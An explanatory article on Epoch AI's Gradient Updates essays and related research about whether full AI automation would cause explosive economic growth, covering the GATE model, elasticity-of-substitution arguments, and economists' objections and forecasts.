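# Epoch AI's Gradient Updates essays on automation, wages and explosive economic growth

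## The newsletter, its authors and the economics behind the essays

Gradient Updates is the weekly newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies the progress of artificial intelligence and its economic effects. Since early 2025, several issues have discussed how fast the world economy would grow, and what human work would earn, if AI systems and machines could do all the work that people do. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. Writers on the subject use "explosive growth" to mean growth above 30% a year, which would double output in under three years.

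On the index page of *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI describes the essays as shorter and more opinionated than its formal reports, and not necessarily endorsed by Epoch as a whole. Matthew Barnett wrote the first of the main essays on growth and wages, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, in January 2025. He put the chance of that outcome within twenty years at about one in three. He then wrote with Ege Erdil about where the economic value of AI will arise. In June 2025 Andrei Potlogea, a lecturer in economics at the University of Edinburgh, and Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, drew lessons from GATE, Epoch's simulation model of AI and growth. A year later Ho wrote *Controlling the capital after AGI* with Philip Trammell, who is described in the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026) as Epoch's head of economics and a research scholar at Stanford. Tamay Besiroglu, at one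 time Epoch's associate director, contributed mainly to the research behind the essays. He wrote a long review of the arguments with Erdil in 2023 and is a co-author of GATE.

In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) launched a company to enable the "full automation of the economy", and put the size of the market at about $60 trillion, the amount the world's workers earn each year. Fortune reported that Barnett had left Epoch by then and that the other two would follow in about a month. Mechanize builds simulated work tasks, such as debugging an application, and sells them to AI laboratories, which train models on them by rewarding good performance. Some critics asked whether Epoch's research had been contributing to the development of more powerful AI all along. The founders now have a financial stake in the future they forecast, though their case for explosive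 growth is older than the company. Their case also doesn't depend on AI arriving soon, since Erdil and Besiroglu said on the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* that they expect it in 2045 or later.

### Five concepts

A production function is a formula for calculating output from the amounts of labour, capital and other inputs. A common version is Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is total factor productivity, which stands for technology and organisation. With 100 workers, 100 machines and A equal to 1, output is 100. Doubling the number of workers but not machines raises output only to 162, because each worker now has half as much equipment.

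If the number of machines doubles as well, output reaches 200. Economists call this constant returns to scale, meaning that output rises in the same proportion as the inputs. Barnett defends the assumption with a thought experiment in which copying the whole Earth, including every worker, tool and field, exactly doubles output. Returns are lower when one input can't be copied. For example, if land has an exponent of 0.1 and stays fixed, doubling all the labour and capital raises output to only 187. If ideas are also counted as an input, output more than doubles, because both Earths could use discoveries made on either one.

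An accumulable input is one that investment can increase. Computer chips are an example, because a company can spend this year's profit on them and own more next year. Spending can't produce another million trained adults in that time, or another continent's worth of land.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If a firm's output depends equally on design and assembly, and AI multiplies the design work by 100 while assembly stays the same, output rises about thirtyfold when σ is 2 but slightly less than doubles when σ is ½. In the second case, no amount of extra design work could more than double output. Growth models often express this with a substitution parameter ρ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means σ is below 1. Both sides of the debate generally place σ between tasks below 1 but disagree about how far below.

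A low σ produces the Baumol effect, in which some tasks become cheap while the tasks that do not improve take a growing share of spending and limit total growth. For example, a household might spend $50 a week on manufactured goods and $50 on childcare. If automation cuts the cost of the goods to $5 and the household keeps buying about the same quantities, childcare becomes 91% of its spending, and even free goods would save it only another $5.

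### The argument of the 2023 review

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) base their case on the observation that society can reinvest income to get more machines or energy, but not more labour, the most important input to production. AI that can do a worker's job would change this, because an economy could then use its savings to add workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the effect of investment alone by holding technology fixed and letting investment buy both machines and AI workers. In their model, output grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that society saves. They estimate the cost at about $15,000 per worker, based on chip prices at the time and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. A savings rate of 20%, which Western countries have reached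 in the past, is then enough. But if the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the cost rises to $150,000 and society would have to save its entire income. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies and assumes that software can match the brain's work with the same amount of computation. However, Erdil and Besiroglu expect chips to keep getting cheaper, with the price of computation halving about every two and a half years.

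The next step adds ideas. More workers means more researchers, and a discovery, unlike a building, can be used by more people without leaving less for each. But ideas get harder to find. In the review's equation, productivity's growth rate is proportional to A^(−φ) × I^λ, where A is the level of technology, I is research input, λ measures how far extra effort speeds up discovery, and φ measures how quickly discovery gets harder as technology advances. Erdil and Besiroglu use a λ/φ ratio of 0.32, from an estimate for the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which means 10% more research input eventually raises productivity by about 3%.

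Output pays for machines and AI workers, which produce more output and more ideas, and those ideas raise output again. For growth to accelerate, the returns to scale on the accumulable inputs plus 0.32 must exceed 1. This means that doubling the machines and AI workers, with technology unchanged, must raise output by at least about 60%. Most evidence on present-day economies puts the increase well above that. In the simplest case derived in the review, dY/dt is proportional to Y^(2 − 1/d), where d is the returns to scale over all inputs, including ideas. With d at 1, this is ordinary compound growth. With d at 1.25, the exponent is 1.2, and each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 15%. Taken literally, the equation then implies that output becomes infinite on a definite date. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resource limits would stop the acceleration, but argue that this would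 happen late.

They find support in history. On this theory, growth sped up for millennia because richer societies fed more people, who had more ideas. It stopped speeding up in the twentieth century, when higher incomes no longer led to larger populations. They call the historical evidence "moderately strong" and concede that theories that treat institutions as the main cause of growth deserve some weight.

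A separate calculation covers the case where AI never automates every task. It assumes that humans keep a share f of tasks, workers all move to those tasks, and input to the others becomes unlimited. Output then rises by a factor of f^((1 − ρ)/ρ). If f is 10% and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold, enough for 30% annual growth if the increase happens within about seventeen years. Erdil and Besiroglu rightly trust this argument less than the others. The world's computing hardware when they wrote could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, far short of unlimited input. Their range for ρ also comes from studies of how capital substitutes for labour in the United States, which may be a poor guide to how tasks substitute for one another.

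### Nine objections and an even chance

The review then weighs nine reasons why explosive growth might not follow. It rates five as "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth (a 10–33% probability on its scale): regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI systems too unreliable to deploy, and statistics that miss the growth. It rates the other four as "very unlikely" (1–10%): unexpectedly hard research, the preference for human-made goods, the record of earlier technologies, and physical limits.

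Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear arms control is a better comparison for AI regulation than nuclear power is, because states that restrain themselves would forgo both wealth and military strength. They note that England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers defeated the bans, and England had repealed them by the 1840s. They also expect any restriction to become harder to enforce as training costs fall.

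They quickly dismiss fundamental physical limits as too remote to matter this century, but discuss land and energy at more length. Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as humans use, and towns cover about 1.5% of habitable land, so output could grow a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency. That leaves room for explosive growth only if the transition takes twenty years or less.

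Tasks that are hard to automate could spread the gains over a longer period. In their example, output rises ten-thousandfold over eighty years without growth ever reaching 30% a year. They reply that thirty to forty years is about the slowest plausible transition. They also argue that when tasks depend on one another, automating the last ones releases the most growth, so delay concentrates the gains at the end. They think physical work, which needs capable robots, is the most likely cause of a long delay.

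People may also want some things only from other people, as chess fans still pay to watch humans whom any computer could beat. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this applies to 5–10% of present tasks. With σ at 0.7, output could still rise a thousandfold or more. If the share is 25% and σ is ⅓, output rises eightfold, which counts as explosive growth only if it happens within about eight years. Their judgment of "very unlikely" therefore depends a good deal on the more favorable assumptions.

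Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" (33–66%) if AI arrives that can do most or all tasks, and call any figure below 20% unreasonably low. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report used the same threshold of 30% growth, had tentatively put the chance at 30%. If the nine obstacles they consider were independent, and each had the middle probability of its band, the chance of avoiding all nine would be only about 24%, which is below their range. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the obstacles are correlated, because most of them matter only if σ is low or if large amounts of intelligence turn out to be less useful than expected. That is plausible, but a good part of their optimism rests on a judgement about correlation that they don't quantify.

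### The economists' case

*The Great Inflection?*, published in June 2023, is a written debate between Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, an economist then at the funder Open Philanthropy, about whether AI will cause explosive growth. They meant growth at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for a decade or more. Clancy put the chance at 10–20% once AI can do most or all human tasks, while Besiroglu put it at 65%.

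Clancy reasons from a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which new technology requires many tasks and none can be skipped. Suppose machines take over 1% of the tasks each year and the displaced people move to the remaining tasks, which then get 1% more labour. Suppose also that innovation gets harder, so that every task needs 1% more hours each year. The extra labour offsets the extra difficulty, and growth stays at 2% indefinitely while automation continues. This roughly matches the twentieth century. To break the pattern, automation must either speed up greatly or reach every task.

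Besiroglu replied that bottlenecks make extra workers less useful but not useless. With 75% of tasks automated, ten times as many digital workers might have as much effect as doubling all human inputs, and chips make a tenfold increase feasible. Clancy objected that dock machinery and industrial robots could also have multiplied without limit, yet people moved to other jobs and the growth rate did not change. Besiroglu thought the comparison unfair because each of those machines automated one small segment of production and required costly changes around it, whereas a general AI could take on many tasks at once.

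Clancy instead expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, and diseases take time to progress in a drug trial. Some trades leave no written record for a machine to learn from, others need licences, and in advertising or politics smarter rivals may cancel each other out. He says no single obstacle would be enough to prevent explosive growth, but they add up, and the sectors that escape them become cheap and shrink as a share of the economy. Besiroglu suggested running experiments in parallel or replacing some with simulation. Clancy found much of this speculative. He also found the reply on regulation somewhat circular, because it assumes AI powerful enough to make governments give way. His objections stem from a distrust of growth models used so far outside the conditions they were made to explain. Besiroglu ended by saying that any probability from 25% to 75% would fairly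 reflect the evidence.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a far lower figure by a different method. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, cite his 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 2% in total to US GDP over ten years as the sceptical end of the debate. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the assumptions behind it. AI could affect 20% of tasks, and firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of labour costs on these tasks. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives about 1.2%. Because labour is only part of production costs, the gain in total factor productivity is smaller, at 0.71%, or 0.53% after an allowance for tasks that are harder to learn. This does not directly contradict the 2023 review, because Acemoglu estimates what the AI of the early 2020s will do within ten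 years. His calculation fixes the automated share at 4.6%, so it does not apply to an economy where that share approaches 100%.

Tom Cunningham, an economist who has collected fourteen such forecasts, argues more generally that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. The forecasts in his table fit this explanation fairly well. They range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year to 30 in the GATE model, and only two exceed three points. Those two, GATE and a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, model AI that eventually automates everything.

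Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) cite and reject Cunningham's view in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their survey, which Trammell co-authored, asked economists and others to forecast growth under fixed scenarios of AI progress, so that differing views on AI capability would not affect the forecasts. Most of the disagreement remained. Even in a scenario where AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected US growth of only 3.5% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the economists' 80% range for 2050 in that scenario as 1% to 7%, far below 30%. Their reasons included the decades that electrification took to raise productivity, ageing populations, and the time it takes to build power plants.

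Both findings can be true. Cunningham compared published models, whose results depend largely on how capable they assume AI will be, while Karger and colleagues asked for beliefs, and many economists evidently do not believe what the models imply about very capable AI. The survey is also an imperfect test of the 2023 review. Its scenario describes what AI can do, not what firms and governments let it do, and it covers "most" tasks rather than all of them, a difference that matters enormously in Clancy's model.

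## The GATE model and the case for explosive growth

Because so much depends on whether AI can do most tasks or all of them, a forecast needs to cover the years in between, when AI can do 30% of the world's work, then 50%, then 80%. Epoch AI built GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, to simulate those years. GATE is an integrated assessment model, a type better known from climate economics. It combines a technical model of how computing power makes AI more capable with a model of the whole economy. According to Epoch AI's documentation, Erdil started the project and developed the early prototype, and Potlogea refined the economics. Epoch released the model in March 2025 with a technical paper, *GATE* (2025), and a web page where anyone can change the assumptions and rerun the model.

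### How the model works

The GATE model describes a feedback loop. Investment buys effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Some of this compute trains AI systems, and the size of the largest training run sets f, the fraction of tasks that AI can do. The rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks and raise output. Part of the extra output pays for more compute.

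Society can add effective compute by buying chips, designing better chips or finding better algorithms. Better algorithms get more out of every chip already in use, while better designs help only new purchases. Because chip factories take about two years to build, the model makes costs rise steeply with the pace of expansion, roughly to the fourth power. About 30% of the chip stock wears out each year.

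GATE links training compute to automation with a simple curve. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. Beyond a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do every task at 10^36.5 effective operations. The last figure comes from a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and users can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations, far below this range. But the model also lets AI systems make up for less training by computing for longer on each task, which can be worth up to about 300 times more training. With the default settings, the share of tasks AI can do begins to rise once the largest run has grown a little over 200-fold.

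Harder tasks also need more compute per digital worker, from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. The compute initially available for running AI, 10^28 operations a year, could support ten trillion workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest.

In GATE, a single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, divides world output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research, and divides compute between training and running AI. The planner aims to maximise the value a typical household gets from consumption over time, discounting future benefits at 5% a year. By default, the planner knows for certain that full automation is possible and how much compute it requires.

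### Output and the Baumol limit

For a task that AI can do, the model simply adds digital workers to human ones. Only humans can do the other tasks. The total, called effective labour, is

T = (∫₀¹ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where i numbers the tasks from the easiest (0) to the hardest (1), and T_i is the labour on task i. The default ρ is −0.65, which means an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Epoch's team took roughly the midpoint of the ρ values implied by published elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87. Like the range in the 2023 review, these estimates are for capital and labour, not for pairs of tasks.

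Output then depends on effective labour and other inputs:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

K is ordinary capital, A is total factor productivity, and F is an input that investment can't increase, such as land. By default α is 0.35 and μ is 0, so land places no limit on growth. A is constant, so AI in the model never invents a better medicine or a more efficient factory. *GATE* explains that letting productivity respond to AI would often produce growth that becomes infinite in finite time, which the method for finding the planner's best choices can't easily handle. The model therefore covers only the first half of the 2023 argument and leaves out the feedback from ideas.

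To see the Baumol limit, suppose that AI supplies unlimited labour to half the tasks and people stay where they are. Because ρ is negative, T_i^ρ falls to zero for the automated tasks, and only the human half remains in the sum. Effective labour becomes 0.5^(1/−0.65), about 2.9 times its old level. If the displaced people move to the other half, each remaining task has twice as many workers and effective labour rises 5.8-fold. Output rises by less at first, about 2-fold or 3.1-fold, because each worker has less equipment. It rises by the full amount only after capital has caught up. The same calculation for other values of f gives these limits:

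| Share of tasks with unlimited AI labour | Effective labour if people stay | Effective labour if people move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 35 times | 350 times |
| 99% | 1,200 times | 120,000 times |

For any fixed f, effective labour has a ceiling, so fast growth can continue only if f keeps rising. The last tasks to be automated matter most, as Erdil and Besiroglu had argued in 2023. The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. If half the tasks are automated and workers don't move to the remaining ones, effective labour can rise at most 32-fold at the mildest setting GATE allows (ρ = −0.2), but only 1.15-fold at the harshest (ρ = −5).

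### What the simulations found

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, put growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho, who described the results in more detail in June 2025, had expected explosive growth at or near full automation. But with the default settings, growth could pass 20% a year when AI was able to do only 30% of tasks, and it passed 30% a year when AI could do around 50–70% of them. Much harsher values of ρ usually didn't prevent a large acceleration.

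They then added three frictions to slow the model down. The first makes the planner undervalue research, as a company does when its competitors share the benefits. The second makes investors unsure how far automation can go, with a 50% chance that it stops at 30% of tasks. The third prevents displaced workers from ever changing tasks. Even with all three, growth was 12% a year at 40% automation and became explosive around full automation. The 12% rate is about the peak reached by the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

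These results depend on both the level of f and how fast it rises. With people moving freely, going from 10% to 30% automation can raise output by at most about half while capital is fixed, or by about 90% once capital has caught up. An economy growing at 20% a year would grow by that much in roughly two to three and a half years. Growth of 20% at 30% automation is therefore possible only if f is rising quickly, and how quickly it rises depends on the assumed curve and how much the planner invests. If AI took twenty years to go from 10% to 30% of tasks, automation would add only 2–3 percentage points to annual growth under the same equations.

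Potlogea and Ho argue for a "third way", in which people are optimistic about AI's effect on growth without being very confident. They reject both the view that growth above 30% this century has less than a 1% chance of being possible and the view that the chance is above 99%. Nearly everyone in the earlier debate falls between these two views, including Clancy with his estimate of 10–20%. Potlogea and Ho are more critical of the confident sceptics, whom they consider dominant among economists. They think a standard growth model with realistic AI engineering produces large accelerations more often than not, and that the sceptics need to explain why the model is wrong.

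### Predictions against actual investment and growth

Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that two of the model's outputs are hard to believe. The default simulation has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. It also puts the best level of AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. (The March announcement said 20%, or nearly $20 trillion.) The planner spends so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year and AI would capture much of that after full automation, so achieving full automation even slightly sooner is worth an enormous sum.

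Actual spending was far lower. Epoch estimated that compute investment was about $200 billion in 2024. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together reported roughly $400 billion of capital spending for 2025, much of it on AI data centres. That was less than 2% of GATE's recommended investment. Early in 2026, the four companies planned to spend more than $600 billion that year. World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were also close to 3%.

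Potlogea and Ho looked for the cause of the gap in investment. Making the planner undervalue research barely changed the model's figure for 2025. Adding uncertainty about how far automation can go lowered it from 24% of world output to about 15%, still dozens of times the actual level. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or special taxes, that robots may cost more than the model assumes, and that people may follow the crowd or expect life to go on as usual. Investors may also see that the model is wrong in some important way. Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main cause. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they say the harms of AI development count against this.

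The gap seems at least as good a reason to doubt the model. Investors have strong incentives to notice a return that large, and the model's planner is certain about full automation, while no investor is. The low growth of 2025 and 2026 is not a separate failure, though, because GATE's early growth comes from investment that never took place. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the first simulated years can differ greatly from reality, since the planner starts spending optimally at once, and that users should trust the general patterns more than the numbers. That advice is reasonable, but it means GATE is of little use for predicting dates.

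### Doubts about the automation curve

Philip Trammell considers the curve from compute to automation the model's greatest source of uncertainty. In a discussion with Ho on Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, he doubted that anyone could name an amount of training compute that would guarantee full automation, and he called the interpolation between today and that point "totally made up". Ho largely agreed about the interpolation, but asked what modellers should use instead. Trammell suggested waiting until AI has completely taken over some tasks, then measuring how much of the remaining work disappears each time models double in size. He praised the research group METR for already doing something similar with the length of tasks AI can complete.

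Trammell also questions whether work divides into separate tasks at all. He borrows an example from Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI, who had to send him an email about the limits of task-based models and then discuss it with him on a video call. AI could have written the email faster, but she would then have had to learn the AI's wording before the call, so writing it herself saved time overall. In a task-based model, automating the email frees up half her job, but in reality it changes nothing until AI can handle the call too. Trammell expects such links between tasks to delay the effects of AI and then make them more sudden. The links could also make the final effect larger, because one AI system could keep track of far more connected work than any person can. Despite these doubts about the method, he thinks growth of about ten times today's rate is more likely than not within fifty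 years.

The economists Seth Benzell, of Chapman University, and Andrey Fradkin, of Boston University, tested the web version in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds. When Fradkin changed the setting for how early automation begins, the boom moved from 2027 to 2028. Benzell chose the most pessimistic values he could enter and still got 10% growth in 2030. He objected that a useful planning tool should at least allow for a future without a takeoff. GATE can cap automation at, say, 80% of tasks, but Epoch AI's documentation says that growth on the way to a high cap looks much the same. A cap doesn't fix the main problem, which is how quickly the model reaches that level of automation.

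Physical work makes that speed especially doubtful. GATE treats AI software as a perfect substitute for human labour in every task it can do, and leaves out the robots that many tasks would need. According to the March announcement, this omission is one cause of the model's unrealistic investment figures. Benzell noted that even if AI could do all remote work, which he put at about a quarter of the total, firms would have to automate practically all of it almost immediately to reach 20% growth by 2027. Fradkin compared building the robots to replacing the world's cars with electric ones, which is still far from finished.

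### Elasticities, markets and new tasks

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, recommended publishing it in a leading journal. He expected its treatment of chips and algorithms to become a benchmark for other economists. But he thought fixing ρ was a significant limitation, since the relationship between people and AI will change as AI improves. An AI that handles routine work may make an experienced employee more valuable for a few years before replacing them. Golub warned that many of the model's qualitative results might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed widely across the economy.

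Benzell made the related complaint that a single ρ implies that trimming hedges and driving buses substitute for each other as easily as any other two tasks. Most pairs of tasks may be fairly good substitutes, he argued, but the few that are not will hold the economy back, so he advised users to choose a ρ that makes tasks less substitutable than the average suggests. This is a strong objection to the default value, but a weaker one to the claim that growth eventually speeds up, because Potlogea and Ho also found large accelerations when tasks were much less substitutable, given the rapid automation that the model assumes.

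GATE also has only one consumer good, so it can't show what happens when some products become cheap and others don't. Trammell thinks this Baumol effect could continue even after full automation, as people eventually have enough of the goods that are easy to make and shift their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Measured GDP might then grow slowly for a while even as the world changed dramatically, though he doubts that growth could stay as low as today's indefinitely.

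Both reviewers questioned the use of a planner in place of markets. Golub accepted it as a starting point, because a planner's choices match those of ideal markets apart from the side effects of research. Real companies may invest too little because others copy their discoveries, or too much because they are racing for a monopoly. They also don't bear all the harm AI may cause, so slower development could be better for society. He recommended adding taxes and subsidies to the model. A year earlier, Benzell had told Besiroglu to let users set the savings rate. He argued that if income moves from workers to owners of capital, those owners' saving will matter more than the preferences of an imaginary average household. He also argued that governments can change total saving by running deficits.

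The model also omits new tasks for humans. Golub's example is taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs, which could employ more people as AI discovers more drugs. If new human tasks appeared fast enough, f might never approach 1, and the very large multiples at the bottom of the table would be out of reach. *GATE* acknowledges nearly all of these omissions and explains many of them by the difficulty of solving a more complicated model. Potlogea and Ho warn that a modeller who keeps adding obstacles until growth looks normal may be forcing the answer. This warning is fair, but it applies equally to a curve that leads to full automation by assumption.

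### The complaint from the other side

Some AI researchers think GATE is far too conservative. They expect AI systems to improve their own software very rapidly, without many more chips or a much larger economy. Potlogea and Ho concede that GATE practically rules this out. In the model, software could become hundreds or thousands of times more efficient within a year only if the economy grew by more than 1,000% a year.

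This is because progress in the research equation depends on money spent, not on the number or ability of AI researchers. Under the default settings, doubling spending on software research speeds up progress by only about 10%, and doubling the speed takes about 140 times as much money. The model also caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level. Epoch's team chose these values from limited evidence and calls the software limit "highly speculative".

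Despite their doubts about 2027, Benzell and Fradkin agree that part of the model is too cautious. In GATE, all the world's work can be automated without any invention outside computing. Fradkin gives the example of a warehouse that uses AI to decide when to run its heating and cooling. This makes the building cheaper to operate without replacing any workers, a gain the model cannot account for.

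## Bottlenecks in production, research and adoption

In the GATE model, AI eventually takes over every kind of work. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett studied a more limited change, in which AI does all the work people can do from home with a computer, but no physical work. He thought this stage might come first because robots had advanced more slowly than AI software. A robot that could clean a whole suburban house still seemed years away.

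### What remote work alone could add

Barnett had the language model GPT-4o judge which tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, could be done remotely, and it chose about 34%. Few jobs consist only of such tasks. In just 13% of occupations, the five most important tasks can all be done remotely.

He then calculates output from remote labour, R, and in-person labour, N:

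Y = A × [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight on remote labour, α, is 0.34. Let R, N and A equal 1 today, so output is also 1. Suppose AI multiplies remote labour by 1,000, and half of the displaced workers take in-person jobs. In-person workers then rise from 66% to 83% of the workforce, so N becomes 1.26. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.34/1,000 + 0.66/1.26), or about 1.9. The remote term is almost zero, so only more in-person work could raise output further. If σ is 10, ρ is 0.9 and the remote term is about 170, so output rises roughly 300-fold.

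Barnett thinks the high value is closer to the truth, mainly because of the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Part of that fall came from people who stopped working. Fitting the formula to US data since 2008 gave him a σ of 12.9, which he says readers should treat with great caution. He also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most were between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias suggested about 4. His low value of 0.5, which he considers an extreme case, comes from studies of food and other goods. He expects automated remote work to make the US economy at least ten times larger. If that took a decade, growth would average 26% a year, slightly below the explosive threshold.

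The pandemic is weak evidence for such a high σ. One critic replied to Barnett that the tasks that moved online in 2020 were the ones best suited to remote work, and that large government payments supported output at the same time. The critic's main objection is that σ can change, so a value measured when a third of workers switched to remote work may not hold when remote labour grows a thousandfold.

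The critic illustrates this with an economy of accountants and bricklayers. Accounting is mostly remote work and bricklaying is mostly in-person, but both firms need some of each and can hardly replace one with the other. Customers switch easily between the two firms' products. As remote labour becomes plentiful, accounting gets cheaper and customers buy more of it, so σ for the whole economy starts at about 10. But extra accounting work still requires some in-person labour, so once all the in-person workers have moved to accounting, more remote labour adds almost nothing. Output can rise to at most 2.3 times its original level if accounting needs a quarter of its labour in person, or about fiftyfold if it needs only 1%.

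Both versions of this economy begin with nearly the same σ, so today's data couldn't distinguish between them. The outcome depends on how much in-person work remains in mostly remote activities, and Barnett's finding that few occupations are entirely remote suggests that the amount is often large. The critic also doubts that 0.5 is a safe lower limit for σ, because some studies of how industries substitute between their supplies find values near zero. Barnett weights all tasks equally. Weighting them by wages would help his case, because an earlier study found that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages.

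### Weak links

The Stanford economists Charles Jones, who co-wrote the model behind Clancy's argument, and Christopher Tonetti call tasks "weak links" if they hold back total output when everything around them improves. Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, half the value in GATE. They base this partly on studies of capital and labour and partly on the history of computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, as a σ below 1 would predict.

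If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work makes up a third of GDP and estimate that automating all of it would raise output by only 18%. Barnett's formula gives the same result as theirs when remote labour is unlimited and nobody changes jobs. The difference between 18% and 300-fold therefore comes almost entirely from σ, as the table shows for a thousandfold increase in remote labour.

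| σ | Basis for the value | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if half the displaced workers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | Food and other goods | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 | Dividing line | 10 times | 12 times |
| 4 | Skilled and unskilled workers | 240 times | 240 times |
| 10 | Pandemic | 300 times | 300 times |

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how growth changes as automation spreads. In their model, ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. They estimate that machines in US business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If this continues, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those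 in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The slow scenario supports sceptics less than it appears to. In its central version, growth eventually settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth of 1% a year and Φ measures how strongly output feeds back into ideas and automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95, which gives growth of 19% a year in the very distant future. A Φ of 0.97 would give 32%, which counts as explosive. The historical estimates are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to date when machines took over each task, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

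*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) makes a different criticism, that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, although companies would have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. The model has no digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment, and it can't represent AI that improves itself, because it doesn't separate AI research from other research. Its parameters come from decades before modern AI. These are good reasons to doubt the model's date for any acceleration, but they weaken the argument about weak links less, since digital workers would remove a bottleneck only if they could do the task causing it.

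### Research or ordinary work first

Several leaders of AI companies, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, expect AI to benefit the world mainly through scientific research. Erdil and Barnett disagreed in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. US labour productivity has grown by 1.9% a year since 1988. They estimate that research and development (R&D) contributed about 0.4 percentage points of this, or about 20%, and that giving each worker more capital contributed about half. The United States also spends about twenty times more on labour in general than on research labour, so they expect more value from automating ordinary work than from automating research.

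The 20% figure probably understates the role of research. In standard growth theory, companies keep adding machines per worker largely because better technology keeps the machines worth buying. If the growth in capital results from new technology, research contributed to part of it. By Erdil and Barnett's numbers, research accounts for about half of the growth in total factor productivity, so its full contribution could be closer to 50% than to 20%.

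Their second argument is about AI research. If AI could do this research, better algorithms would allow the same chips to run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Earlier work at Epoch suggested that this loop was about as likely as not to accelerate if research needed only researchers. Erdil and Barnett point out that it also needs experiments, which use a lot of computing power. The compute available for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests a link. If σ between researchers and experiments were 0.7, as one study found for labour and capital in US manufacturing, the loop would fade before software became ten times more efficient. They concede that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research.

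They also think AI will take over ordinary jobs before it can replace researchers. They listed fourteen tasks of a medical scientist, such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, and judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six of them, including just one of the five most important.

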